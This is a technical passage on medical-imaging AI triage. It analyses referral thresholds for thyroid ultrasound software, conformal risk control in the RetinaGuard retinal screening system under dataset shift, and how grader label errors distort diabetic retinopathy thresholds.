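
### The same rules on TN3K

On TN3K, the 80% policy referred 63.0% of images, about twice its internal rate of 31.1%. The stricter 50% policy referred 83.7%, compared with 52.9% on TN5000 in an earlier version of the paper. Both policies therefore referred about 31 or 32 percentage points more on TN3K. The abstract gives the 31.1% and 83.7% figures, but they come from different policies, so comparing them would wrongly suggest a rise of 53 points.

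The table compares the two collections. The internal figures for the 50% policy come from the earlier version, whose results differed slightly (it gave 28.5% instead of 31.1% for the 80% policy). The two risk figures follow from the published rates and counts.

| Measure | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate, 80% policy | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Referral rate, 50% policy | 52.9% | 83.7% |
| Positive predictive value, 50% policy | 97.4% | 76.6% |
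| Selective risk, 50% policy | about 2.5% | 22% |
| Marginal unsafe rate, 50% policy | about 1.2% | 3.6% |
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |

The first gate of the 50% policy let through only 20.5% of TN3K images. Its threshold of 0.00205 was so strict that, for an image with an average probability of 0.5, a typical spread of about three percentage points between the networks is enough to exceed it.

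Referring so many cases kept the marginal unsafe rate fairly low, but the software was wrong in 22 of the 100 decisions it still made alone. In all 22, it recommended a biopsy for a benign nodule.

Much of the extra referral was also poorly targeted. Sadib and colleagues ranked images by mutual information and averaged the marginal unsafe rate over every possible coverage. On TN5000 the average was 2.7%, against 5.5% for random referral. On TN3K it was 15.1%, and the software's error rate of 33.2% implies 16.6% for random referral. Disagreement between the networks had thus lost most of its ability to identify errors, a result close to the ranking failure on retinal photographs. A simpler score based on the averaged probability had done better than mutual information on TN5000, with an average of 2.3%, but the researchers kept mutual information because they had set out to study disagreement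 between networks.

Letting more images through the first gate did not keep reducing the workload either. On TN3K, the 90% and 95% policies referred more images than the 80% policy. This is probably because a looser first gate admits harder images to the threshold-setting data, so the two probability cut-offs must be further apart to meet the same targets.

Some of the shift came from how the researchers prepared the images. For TN5000, they cropped each image around a hand-drawn box and stretched the crop to a square. For TN3K, they derived the box from an outline of the nodule, kept the crop's proportions and filled the remaining space with black. They could not separate the effect of this difference from the effect of new scanners and patients. A hospital that prepared its images exactly as in TN5000 might see a smaller rise in referrals. The rise could also be larger, because people had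 already located the nodule in both datasets, and in clinical use the software or its operator would have to find it.

### The effect of disease frequency

TN3K also had far fewer malignant images than TN5000, and this alone changes the results. The counts for the 80% policy on TN5000 show how:

| Software's action | Malignant images | Benign images |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy recommendation | 79.8% | 10.4% |
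| No-biopsy suggestion | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Referral to a radiologist | 19.8% | 59.5% |

If these percentages stay fixed, the results can be calculated for any prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, for example, 1,000 patients would include 50 with malignant nodules and 950 with benign nodules. Of these, 40 patients with malignant nodules and 99 with benign nodules would receive a biopsy recommendation, so the positive predictive value would be 40 / 139, or 29%.

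| Prevalence | Referral rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 29% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 54% | 58% | 99.8% |
| 38% (as in TN3K) | 44% | 83% | 99.2% |
| 71% (as in TN5000) | 31% | 95% | 96.8% |

Sadib and colleagues made a similar calculation. As prevalence increased from 5% to 70%, the positive predictive value rose from 29.3% to 94.8% and the negative predictive value fell from 99.95% to 97.9%.

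A clinic where one nodule in ten is malignant should therefore not plan for a referral rate of 31%. Even if its images looked exactly like those in TN5000, more than half would go to a radiologist, because the software refers benign nodules three times as often as malignant ones. The percentages for benign nodules may not hold in such a clinic, however. Doctors had biopsied the benign nodules in TN5000, so many of them had presumably looked suspicious, and more ordinary ones may be easier to clear.

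By the same calculation, the 80% policy would have referred 44% of TN3K images with the TN5000 percentages, so the lower disease prevalence accounts for roughly 13 of the 32 additional percentage points. The remaining 19 have other causes, such as image appearance, cropping and chance differences between the trained systems.

The positive predictive value is easier to analyse using odds, the number of malignant nodules per benign one. A biopsy recommendation multiplies the odds of malignancy by a factor that does not depend on prevalence. Under the 50% policy, this factor was about 15 on TN5000. The same factor would give a positive predictive value of 90% on TN3K, where the odds before the recommendation were 236 to 378. The observed value was 76.6%, from 72 malignant and 22 benign nodules, which corresponds to a factor of about 5. So roughly a third of the fall from 97.4% on TN5000 came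 from the lower prevalence, and the rest came from the software separating malignant from benign nodules less well.

Prevalence also affects the predicted probabilities. On TN3K the expected calibration error was 19 percentage points. This is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of images that turned out malignant, measured across groups of images with similar predictions. A model whose probabilities are right when 71% of nodules are malignant will give probabilities that are too high when only 38% are. If only prevalence had changed, a nodule with a predicted probability of 50% would have had a true probability of about 20% on TN3K. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct this part of the error with a single adjustment to the odds, which would leave the AUROC at 0.787.

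### Six cleared images

On TN3K, the 50% policy suggested no biopsy for only six images. None of them showed a malignant nodule, so its negative predictive value was 100%.

Six correct decisions could come from a very poor rule. If 39% of the nodules a rule cleared were malignant, it would still have about a 5% chance of clearing six benign ones in a row. TN3K as a whole has the same share of malignant images, so six images drawn at random would have about the same chance of all being benign. The result is mild evidence that the software does better than chance, but it cannot show that the 98% target still holds.

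Sadib and colleagues also report "malignancy capture", the share of malignant images that do not receive a no-biopsy suggestion. It was 100% on TN3K, but this measure counts a referral as a success. Of the 236 malignant images, the software recommended a biopsy for 72 and sent the other 164 to a radiologist. A program that referred every image would also score 100%. The researchers attribute the result mainly to how many images were referred.

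### Cut-offs that depend on a few images

The internal test had no change of hospital, scanner or disease frequency, yet the thresholds varied widely from fold to fold. The lower cut-off, the probability of malignancy below which the software would suggest no biopsy, ranged from about 1% to 38%. Referral rates ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%.

The cut-offs came from about 400 images per fold. At the average rate of 8.9%, the software would clear about 35 of them. One malignant image among 35 gives a negative predictive value of 97.1%, which is too low, so a rule that clears so few must clear no malignant images. One malignant image is acceptable only if the rule clears at least 50 images.

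Suppose the lowest-scoring malignant image has a probability of 0.01 and the next has 0.38. If 49 benign images score below 0.38, a cut-off of 0.38 clears 50 images, of which 49 are benign, and so exactly meets the 98% requirement. If only 48 benign images score below 0.38, the same cut-off gives 97.96% and fails. Every cut-off between 0.01 and 0.38 also fails, because it clears the same malignant image and no more benign ones, so the cut-off has to drop to 0.01. One benign image more or less in the sample can therefore move the cut-off across most of the range seen in the study.

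The small threshold sets are one source of variation. Another is that each fold had newly trained networks, whose scores may have followed a somewhat different scale. Chance differences between the test sets matter less. With 1,000 test images per fold, they would typically move a referral rate of 31% by no more than about three percentage points in either direction, but the observed rates lay about eight points above and below that figure.

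This variation also affects the comparison with TN3K. For that test, Sadib and colleagues trained one more set of five networks and set its thresholds on 499 images. They used all 5,000 TN5000 images to build this final system, so they had none left to measure its referral rate on that dataset. The 31.1% is an average over the five earlier systems, one per fold, and the final system might have referred 25% or 38% of new TN5000 images. Its 63.0% referral rate on TN3K is far outside the range of the five folds, so the change of dataset clearly raised the workload, but the size of the increase is uncertain by several percentage points.

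Setting a more dependable lower cut-off requires many more labelled images. To show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of cleared nodules are benign, a hospital would need a fixed cut-off to clear 149 nodules, all of them benign. If the cut-off cleared 8.9% of images, the rate on TN5000, this would take about 1,700 labelled images, separate from those used to choose the cut-off. If it cleared only six in 614, the rate of the 50% policy on TN3K, it would take about 15,000.

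## Multi-disease retinal screening: a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control sets thresholds with a proven statistical guarantee, and it accounts for cut-offs that perform well by luck, like those of the thyroid software. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applied it to retinal photographs.

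RetinaGuard uses a version of RETFound trained on RFMiD, a public collection of 3,200 photographs from three cameras. For each photograph, the network classifies the eye as normal or abnormal and identifies which of 24 diseases it has. A decision counts as unsafe if the normal-or-abnormal answer is wrong or if the network misses any disease. Wrongly adding a disease doesn't count, because it leads to a review anyway. By this strict definition, the network made unsafe decisions on 229 of the 640 test photographs (35.8%).

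A second, smaller model estimates the probability that a decision is unsafe, mostly from measures of the network's uncertainty. RetinaGuard accepts decisions whose predicted risk is at or below the threshold and refers the rest to a human.

### Setting the threshold

Sulman and colleagues set the threshold using 384 labelled photographs that they had not used to train or tune any model. Papers on conformal methods call this a calibration set. Each photograph has a loss of 1 if the software accepts an unsafe decision about it, and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is raised, the software accepts more cases, which can add unsafe acceptances but never remove any, so the total loss cannot fall.

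Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(unsafe acceptances + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of threshold-setting images and α is the target for the marginal unsafe rate. With 384 images and a 5% target, the number of unsafe acceptances plus one can be at most 0.05 × 385 = 19.25, so the rule allows 18. To apply it, one sorts the photographs by predicted risk, counts unsafe decisions from the lowest risk upwards, and puts the threshold just below the nineteenth. A 2% target would allow six unsafe acceptances and a 10% target 37.

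The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. If the next patient's photograph is exchangeable with the 384, it is equally likely to be any of the combined 385. A threshold that allows 19 unsafe acceptances among all 385 therefore gives the next patient a 19/385, or 4.9%, chance of being one of them. Nobody knows yet whether the decision about that patient is unsafe, so the rule counts it as unsafe and allows only 18 among the 384. If the decision turns out to be safe, the threshold was lower than necessary, but this cannot increase the loss, because the loss never falls as the threshold rises.

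### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is an average over both the choice of threshold-setting images and the next patient, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. One hospital's threshold can be worse than average, especially if it comes from a small sample. A 5% target requires at least 19 images, and with exactly 19 the rule allows no unsafe acceptances among them. If many hospitals set thresholds from 19 images with software that is often wrong, about 14% of them (0.9 to the power of 19) would have a true marginal unsafe rate above 10%. With 384 images, almost none would. When Sulman and colleagues repeatedly re-split their data, the rate averaged 4.9%, but in a tenth of the splits it was about 6.9% or higher.

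A hospital may prefer a guarantee about the specific threshold it will use. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides one by testing the hypothesis that the risk at a candidate threshold is above the target. The method rejects this hypothesis only if the observed errors are so few that they would be unlikely at that level of risk. Testing can begin with the strictest threshold and move to looser ones, stopping the first time the hypothesis is not rejected. With a chosen probability, often 90%, the true risk at the selected threshold is within the target.

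Learn-then-Test doesn't require a loss that only grows as the software accepts more images. It can therefore also limit selective risk, the share of accepted decisions that are unsafe, which falls whenever the software accepts another correct decision. Suppose a threshold accepts 172 images and the target for selective risk is 20%. An exact binomial test at the 10% level allows at most 27 unsafe decisions among them, or 16%, which leaves a safety margin below the target. RetinaGuard used this method to certify a selective risk below 20% with 90% probability, and the software accepted 44.8% of test cases.

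Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a 2026 project at Harvard, instead limits the average error rate among patients whose cases the software decides alone. In a test with 39 eye conditions and a 5% limit, it selected an average of 119 patients for the software to decide alone, with an error rate of 4.8%. It also needs labelled cases from the place where it will be used.

### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

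With a 5% target, RetinaGuard accepted 37.7% of the RFMiD test photographs and had a marginal unsafe rate of 5.5%. That rate corresponds to 35 photographs, compared with 32 at the target, and chance could easily explain the difference. Sulman and colleagues then applied the same system to ODIR-5K, a collection of photographs from different patients and cameras.

| Measure | RFMiD | ODIR-5K |
|---|---|---|
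| Referral rate | 62.3% | 87.4% |
| Accepted | 37.7% | 12.6% |
| Marginal unsafe rate | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Selective risk | about 15% | about 54% |
| AUROC, normal or abnormal | 0.974 | 0.663 |
| AUROC, predicted risk as a sign of errors | 0.766 | 0.558 |

The selective risks can be calculated from the published rates. The software would accept 377 of every 1,000 RFMiD photographs, and 55 of those would be unsafe. It would accept only 126 of every 1,000 ODIR-5K photographs, and 68 of those would be unsafe.

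Selective risk rose almost fourfold, but the marginal unsafe rate rose by little more than a percentage point because coverage fell to a third of its old value. As with the thyroid software, extra referrals made up for worse automated decisions. Software that accepted 12.6% of cases and was wrong on 39% of them would still meet the 5% target. On RFMiD, even accepting 14% of cases at random would meet the target on average. A hospital that sees "5% unsafe" should therefore ask for the coverage too.

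Some of the apparent errors on ODIR-5K come from its labels, which the researchers derived from short diagnostic keywords (the next section covers how wrong labels distort a threshold). The published figures do not separate labelling errors from the software's mistakes, so 54% may overstate the danger to patients. But the guarantee is about agreement with the reference standard, and a change in labelling breaks exchangeability just as a new camera does.

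The average predicted risk rose from 0.357 on RFMiD to 0.489 on ODIR-5K, which explains the extra referrals. But predicted risk was only slightly better than chance at ranking errors above correct predictions, so much of the extra human reading was poorly targeted. Mutual information, measured here as disagreement between 20 runs of the network with Monte Carlo dropout, hardly changed (0.029 and 0.027), so a department that monitored only this measure would have missed the shift.

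### Comparison at equal referral rates

Sulman and colleagues also compared RetinaGuard with simpler methods when each referred the same number of RFMiD test photographs. The table shows the comparison with one of these methods, which refers the photographs on which the network was least confident.

| Referral rate | Photographs referred | Unsafe decisions caught, lowest confidence | Unsafe decisions caught, RetinaGuard | Selective risk, RetinaGuard |
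|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 33 | 48 | 31.4% |
| 20% | 128 | 68 | 82 | 28.7% |
| 30% | 192 | 99 | 119 | 24.6% |

At a 10% referral rate, RetinaGuard caught 21% of the 229 unsafe decisions, and at 20% it caught 36%. It chose photographs reasonably well, since three-quarters of those it referred at the 10% rate had unsafe decisions, but there were too many errors for so few referrals. Even a perfect uncertainty score could have caught only 64 of the 229 at that rate. A department that can review only a tenth of its photographs therefore needs a more accurate network more than a better referral score.

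RetinaGuard's advantage over the confidence score was modest. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was statistically significant only at a 5% referral rate, where RetinaGuard caught 26 errors and the confidence score caught 12. The system can also use a second diagnostic network, but this barely helped, because both networks were wrong on 160 of the 229 unsafe cases.

The second network helped more when the researchers repeated the study with a weaker version of RETFound. At a 20% referral rate, RetinaGuard caught 119 of 280 unsafe decisions, compared with 88 for the confidence score. With the threshold set for a 5% marginal unsafe rate, it accepted 37.0% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the confidence score. But the second network was better at recognising disease than either version of the main one (mean AUROC 0.952, compared with 0.925 for the original and 0.896 for the weaker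 version). A hospital with access to both networks could use the second as its main one, but the study did not test this.

### The image-quality gate

Before any diagnosis, RetinaGuard measures nine properties of each photograph, including sharpness, brightness and contrast, and uses them to calculate how far the photograph is from typical ones. If it is further from typical than 99% of the photographs used to tune the system, it goes straight to a human.

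To test this gate, Sulman and colleagues digitally degraded the test photographs. Severe blur made 72.0% of decisions unsafe, yet the average predicted risk fell from 0.357 to 0.125, so the threshold alone would have accepted more of these photographs. Without the gate, the marginal unsafe rate reached 53.1% under the most harmful damage. With the gate, the highest rate was 28.0%, under severe loss of contrast, which the nine measurements only partly detected. For the weaker version of RETFound, the gate lowered the highest rate from 60.2% to 7.7%.

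The gate is useful because it doesn't depend on the diagnostic network's own estimate of its uncertainty. But it can only catch the kinds of damage it measures, so a sharp, well-lit photograph from an unfamiliar population could pass. Digital blur may also differ from the faults that occur in a clinic.

### Weighting the old cases

The original proof guarantees very little once exchangeability fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general bound for conformal risk control under any shift, but it adds the difference between old and new data once for every threshold-setting image. With 384 images, a difference of 1% (in total variation distance, the largest gap between two populations in the probability of any event) would raise the limit from 5% to 389%. Rescaling the software's probabilities doesn't help either. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026),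 which studies the outlining of retinal blood vessels, proves that rescaling leaves the selected pixels and the risk unchanged.

One proposed repair gives more weight to old cases that resemble those at the new site. The ideal weight of an image is its probability at the new site divided by its probability at the old one. If w is the weight of the new patient's image, the rule becomes

(total weight of unsafe acceptances + w) / (total weight of old cases + w) ≤ α

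With equal weights, this is the original rule. The weighted version keeps the guarantee if the weights are correct and the same image would have the same true answer at both sites. It therefore cannot correct for a change in labelling, such as the one between RFMiD and ODIR-5K. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends a simpler form of weighting for changes in disease frequency, in which a hospital that knows its own frequencies weights or resamples the old cases to match them.

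The ideal image weights are unknown, so researchers estimate them by training a classifier to tell the two sites apart. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of coming from the new site, that image's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p). *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) uses this approach for measurements on three-dimensional scans. According to *COMPASS* (2025), which also concerns measurements from medical images, estimating the weights makes the guarantee only approximate and dependent on how accurate the estimates are. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the estimates can vary widely when the two sites have few similar images.

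Medical images from different sites can be so easy to tell apart that the method cannot set a useful threshold. Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.001 to each of 384 old images and p = 0.999 to a new one. The old images have a total weight of about 0.4, and the new one has a weight of 999. The left side of the rule is above 0.999 at every threshold, so the software must refer the image. In the *Silent Failure* study of three retinal collections, a classifier separated the sites with an AUROC of 1.00, and the weighting left no useful threshold.

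*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes capping the weights and aiming for a slightly stricter target. This makes the estimates more stable, but it adds no information about images that the old site never had. A classifier that separates the sites perfectly is still useful as a warning that the old threshold no longer has a valid guarantee, and it needs no true answers.

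### Labelling local cases

A hospital can also discard the old threshold-setting cases and label a sample of its own. This assumes that future local patients resemble the sample, but it requires no assumption about how the two sites differ, so it would also handle a change in labelling practice.

In the *Silent Failure* study, a threshold set at one site to miss at most 15% of vessel pixels missed 27% at a harder site. Six labelled local images were enough to restore a valid and useful threshold at both shifted sites. Conformal risk control needs at least six images to meet a 15% target, since 1/7 is 14.3%.

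Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, studied software that outlines organs on CT scans. They set a threshold for each of 12 organs so that the software would miss at most 10% of the organ on average. On scans from a new site, the software missed more than this limit for seven organs. For the duodenum, the missed share rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero. A threshold of zero marks the whole scan as adrenal gland, which is as unhelpful as referring every patient.

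For six of the easier organs, 10 to 15 labelled local scans restored the average guarantee with a usable threshold. A stronger guarantee, which holds with 90% probability for the chosen threshold, required 25 to 40 scans, depending on which of two statistical methods was used. With 25 scans, up to 17.4% of individual cases for an organ exceeded the 10% limit under the average guarantee, compared with at most 1.0% under the stronger guarantee using the more efficient method. All the local scans came from one site, so the researchers consider these sample sizes optimistic.

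Setting a referral threshold will usually take more local cases than setting one for outlining, because each outlined scan gives a percentage of missed tissue, while each referral decision gives only a 0 or a 1, which provides less information about the average. A hospital that used only 19 images, the minimum for a 5% target, would get the highly variable thresholds described above.

### A threshold for each class

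Class-specific methods set separate thresholds for diseased and healthy cases, or for each disease. If cases within each class look the same as before, the guarantee for each class holds no matter how common the classes become. A new scanner can still invalidate the guarantee by changing how images within a class look.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* why a single threshold can be dangerous. They used conformal prediction, a related method that gives each patient a set of plausible outcomes, to predict which lung cancer patients would die within two years. If the set contained only survival, the system released the patient without human review. The sets were supposed to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients.

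In the new group, 28 of 123 patients died. Adjusting for this lower death rate reduced the share of patients that a model based on clinical data sent to review from 100% to 42.5%, and the model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 91% of patients. However, the system released 39% of the patients who died. The 90% target permits this because it applies to all patients, most of whom survived. With a death rate of 22.8%, it guarantees coverage of only 1 − 0.10 / 0.228, or 56%, among patients who die.

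With separate thresholds, the method released a smaller share of the patients who died (1.7%), but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review. At a 10% error limit, the method needs at least nine deaths in the threshold-setting data to set a finite threshold, without which it cannot release anyone. The samples of 31 patients contained only seven deaths on average. Even with 61 patients, about 14 of whom had died, the review rate was 85%. A second model, based on features of CT scans, showed the same pattern, with 98% of patients going to review under separate thresholds.

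*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) reports more success with photographs of skin lesions. With an existing method, the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 96.4% of accepted images from a new collection, but for only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. The paper's method raised the figure for this condition to 97.0% by giving additional protection to classes that do badly in validation data. This improvement was observed rather than guaranteed, because the proof still requires new cases to be exchangeable with old ones within each protected class.

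Setting a separate threshold for each of RetinaGuard's diseases would require far more labelled photographs. Limiting missed cases of a disease to 5% requires at least 19 eyes with that disease. Sulman and colleagues included diseases with as few as ten training photographs, so the 384 photographs used to set the threshold probably contain only two or three examples of the rarest diseases.

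## Diabetic retinopathy grading: the effect of wrong labels on a threshold

A hospital that labels local cases to reset a threshold needs those labels to be right, because a wrong label looks the same as a software mistake when the hospital measures error recall. In diabetic retinopathy, the label is usually somebody's reading of a photograph, often on the international five-grade scale (none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative). Moderate disease or worse generally counts as referable.

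### Three wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose software is wrong on 5% of images, and all of these errors fall within the most uncertain 20%. A department could catch every error by referring that 20%. Now suppose 3% of the yes-or-no labels are flipped at random.

| Per 10,000 images | Most uncertain 20% | Other 80% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Real errors that a flipped label hides | 15 | 0 | 15 |
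| Correct decisions that a flipped label turns into errors | 45 | 240 | 285 |
| Apparent errors | 530 | 240 | 770 |

The apparent error rate is 7.7%. It equals e + η − 2eη, where e is the real error rate and η (eta) is the share of flipped labels.

Catching 95% of the 770 apparent errors means catching about 732. The most uncertain 20% of images contain only 530 of them, so the other 202 must come from the 240 scattered evenly over the remaining 8,000 images. To catch those 202, the department must refer about 6,700 more images, which raises the referral rate to 87%. The software had classified all of these extra images correctly.

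Which images have wrong labels matters more than how many do. If all 300 wrong labels were among the 2,000 most uncertain images, there would be 650 apparent errors, and referring 20% of the images would still catch them all.

Random flips also keep the apparent selective risk from falling much below 3% at any threshold in this example. A referral curve can therefore give a rough upper limit on this kind of noise. In the retinal benchmark by Band and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout reached 98.1% accuracy on the American photographs that remained after 70% were referred, so random flips can hardly have affected more than 2% of the labels on those photographs.

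### Errors that the labels hide

Wrong labels can also make software look safer than it is. Suppose no labels are flipped at random, but the graders made the same mistake as the software on 100 of its 500 errors, all of them confident errors outside the most uncertain 20% of images. Only the other 400 errors are then visible. Referring the most uncertain 20% appears to catch every error, but the real error recall is 80%, and the marginal unsafe rate is 1% instead of zero.

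Some common ways of building a reference standard can leave missed disease uncorrected. In the Thai screening study *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), if the software and a regional grader agreed on an image that specialists had not reviewed, their shared grade became the reference, so when both missed disease, both were scored as correct. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, kept the software's answers out of the reference standard. However, its retina specialist reviewed only cases on which two optometrists disagreed, so a miss by both optometrists would have remained.

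### How often graders are wrong

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much a label depends on who assigns it. Three retina specialists independently graded about 1,800 usable photographs from EyePACS clinics, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. The table compares each source's grades with the adjudicated grades for moderate or worse disease, and its last column is calculated from the published rates and counts.

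| Source of the label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 97.5–99.1% | 3.7–4.9% |
| One retina specialist | 74–82% | 99.1–99.3% | 2.7–3.7% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 3.6% |
| Majority of three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 1.9% |

The 3% in the worked example is therefore realistic, but the mistakes were not random. The ophthalmologists' majority vote mislabelled 34 of 210 referable photographs (16%) and 31 of 1,600 others (2%). The specialists' figures may also make them look somewhat more accurate than they were, because the same three people produced the final consensus.

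Most disagreements about the exact grade did not affect the referable label. The most frequent cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny red dot that is usually the first sign of disease, and this mostly changed "mild" to "none". Confusing a microaneurysm with a haemorrhage was more serious because it can change the grade from mild to moderate or the reverse. Dust and lens faults misled graders in the same way on many photographs.

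Krause and colleagues trained their software on almost 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades. They adjudicated only 3,737 others, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them to choose the image resolution, network design and thresholds. The new system's AUROC for moderate or worse disease, measured against adjudicated grades, was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier system. The new system also had more training data and a newer network, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the small adjudicated set alone.

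Their resolution experiment gives more direct evidence. Sharper input images raised AUROC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers used adjudicated grades, but only slightly when they used majority grades. A team with only majority grades might have decided that sharper images were not worth using.

Newer studies also find wide disagreement. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), three graders gave the same five-point grade to 56% of images, split two to one on 39%, and gave three different grades to 5%. The 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists in *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* (2025) matched the dataset's referable label 86.3% of the time. They did worst on moderate disease, the lowest referable grade, where 37.5% of their answers matched the dataset's exact grade.

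If graders disagree mainly on images for which the software's uncertainty is also high, disputed labels do little harm to a referral threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Source Retinal Fluid Segmentation in OCT* (2026) offers some evidence of this overlap in software that outlines fluid in cross-sectional scans of the retina. The software's average uncertainty was 34% higher at pixels where two graders disagreed than where they agreed. The difference is modest and concerns pixels rather than whole images. Real label errors probably fall between the two extremes of the worked example, in which errors are either spread evenly or confined to the most uncertain images.

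### Random error, ambiguity and local convention

Random errors, ambiguity and local conventions each affect a threshold differently when it is moved from one site to another. A second careful reading would probably correct a random error. Ambiguity remains however carefully people read the photograph. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the specialists found that the written definitions did not settle how to grade some borderline photographs, and they had to agree on more precise definitions. A local convention is a consistent difference between sites, such as one hospital grading borderline cases as more severe.

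Random labelling errors can make two hospitals with identical software and patients appear to need different thresholds. In the worked example, referring 20% of images catches 69% of apparent errors if 3% of labels are flipped, but 86% if 1% are. If each hospital aimed to catch 95% of apparent errors, judged by its own labels, the one with 3% flipped would refer 87% of its images and the other about 71%, though 20% would be enough at both.

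Ambiguous images tend to have scores near the disease cut-off, so an uncertainty threshold usually refers them. A hospital with more borderline patients will therefore have a higher referral rate, which is probably appropriate. But the adjudicated label for an ambiguous image is only one panel's decision, and another panel might decide differently, so a target of 95% error recall is partly a target for agreement with that panel.

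The software can make confident errors when local grading conventions differ. If a new hospital counts milder disease as referable, the software may confidently classify those eyes as healthy. Their uncertainty will then fall below the old threshold, so they will not be referred.

Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, show that the written rules alone can change whether a patient is referred. They applied several sets of grading rules to photographs on which annotators had marked the lesions. A patient with microaneurysms and a cotton wool spot (a pale patch where the blood supply has failed) returns for routine screening under England's 2025 definitions but sees a specialist under the 2017 version of the international scale. These two sets of rules disagreed on 153 (26.8%) of the 570 eyes from DDR for which both gave a definite answer.

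That figure depends on the assumption that none of the retinas was swollen, and a colour photograph cannot show swelling. When Rovai and Rovai dropped the assumption, only 147 eyes still had a definite answer under both sets of rules, and the two answers agreed for every eye. Disease was also far more common in the photographs than it would be in a screening population.

They then trained one network on each set of labels, using 310 photographs. The network trained on English labels matched 92.3% of those labels but only 79.7% of the international ones. Under the English rules, 54.2% of these patients would be referred to a specialist, compared with 71.9% under the international rules. Every patient referable under the English rules was also referable under the international ones. For these photographs, a lower cut-off on the disease score could in principle convert the English convention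 into the international one.

This does not work for every eye. An eye with more than 20 microaneurysms in each quarter of the retina and no other signs is referred to a specialist in England but not under the international rules. The reverse is true for an eye with a cotton wool spot. No single cut-off can reproduce both sets of rules, because they rank these two eyes in opposite orders.

A hospital can look for a difference in labelling convention by swapping models with another site. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, labelled the same hip X-rays under a strict and a more inclusive definition of arthritis and trained a network on each set of labels. She scored each network by subtracting the share of predictions that were too low from the share that were too high. The strict network scored 0.12 on its own labels and −0.02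 on the inclusive ones, while the inclusive network scored 0.18 on the strict labels. Blurring the images instead of changing the labels did not move the two networks' scores in opposite directions. However, in simulated data, a change in how disease appeared in the images produced a similar pattern, so hospitals need to compare their images as well.

When graders at two sites disagree, software trained on one site's labels does not always learn that site's convention. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, graders in Houston and at Hadassah had a kappa of 0.65 on 200 retinal scans (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The software agreed about equally with both groups, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.56, although only one group had supplied its training labels.

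Labels mined from chest X-ray reports can go wrong in another way, because a program assigns them from the report's wording without anyone rechecking the image. If the program misreads a phrase, it can repeat the mistake in every report that uses it, so errors may follow a hospital's reporting habits. Such errors may partly explain why the networks of Chapagai and colleagues ranked patients better when tested against radiologists' labels in Hanoi, although the patients and scanners also differed. Measuring the label error rate would require radiologists to reread the original images.

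### Adjudicating the apparent errors

The cheapest way to use experts is to show them only the cases where the software and the label disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, did this with 736,083 photographs from a Chinese screening programme. Ophthalmologists who knew neither answer reviewed a sample of the disagreements:

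| Disagreement | Reviewed | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label referable, software not | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| Software referable, label not | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

Applying these rates to the whole collection changed only 1.2% of labels but raised the software's estimated sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%. Only 6% of photographs originally had a referable label, and about 13% of those labels were wrong.

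Having two ophthalmologists read 3,590 photographs takes about 7,200 readings, plus a senior colleague's time to settle disputes. Reviewing only the photographs where the software and the label disagree is biased, because it can show that an apparent error was a correct decision but cannot uncover an error that the software and the label share.

Wang and colleagues therefore also checked some of the agreed cases. Among 1,000 photographs that both had called non-referable, they found one error (0.1%). This is reassuring, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%. Across the 632,457 such photographs in the collection, that rate would mean about 3,500 missed cases and a sensitivity of about 85%.

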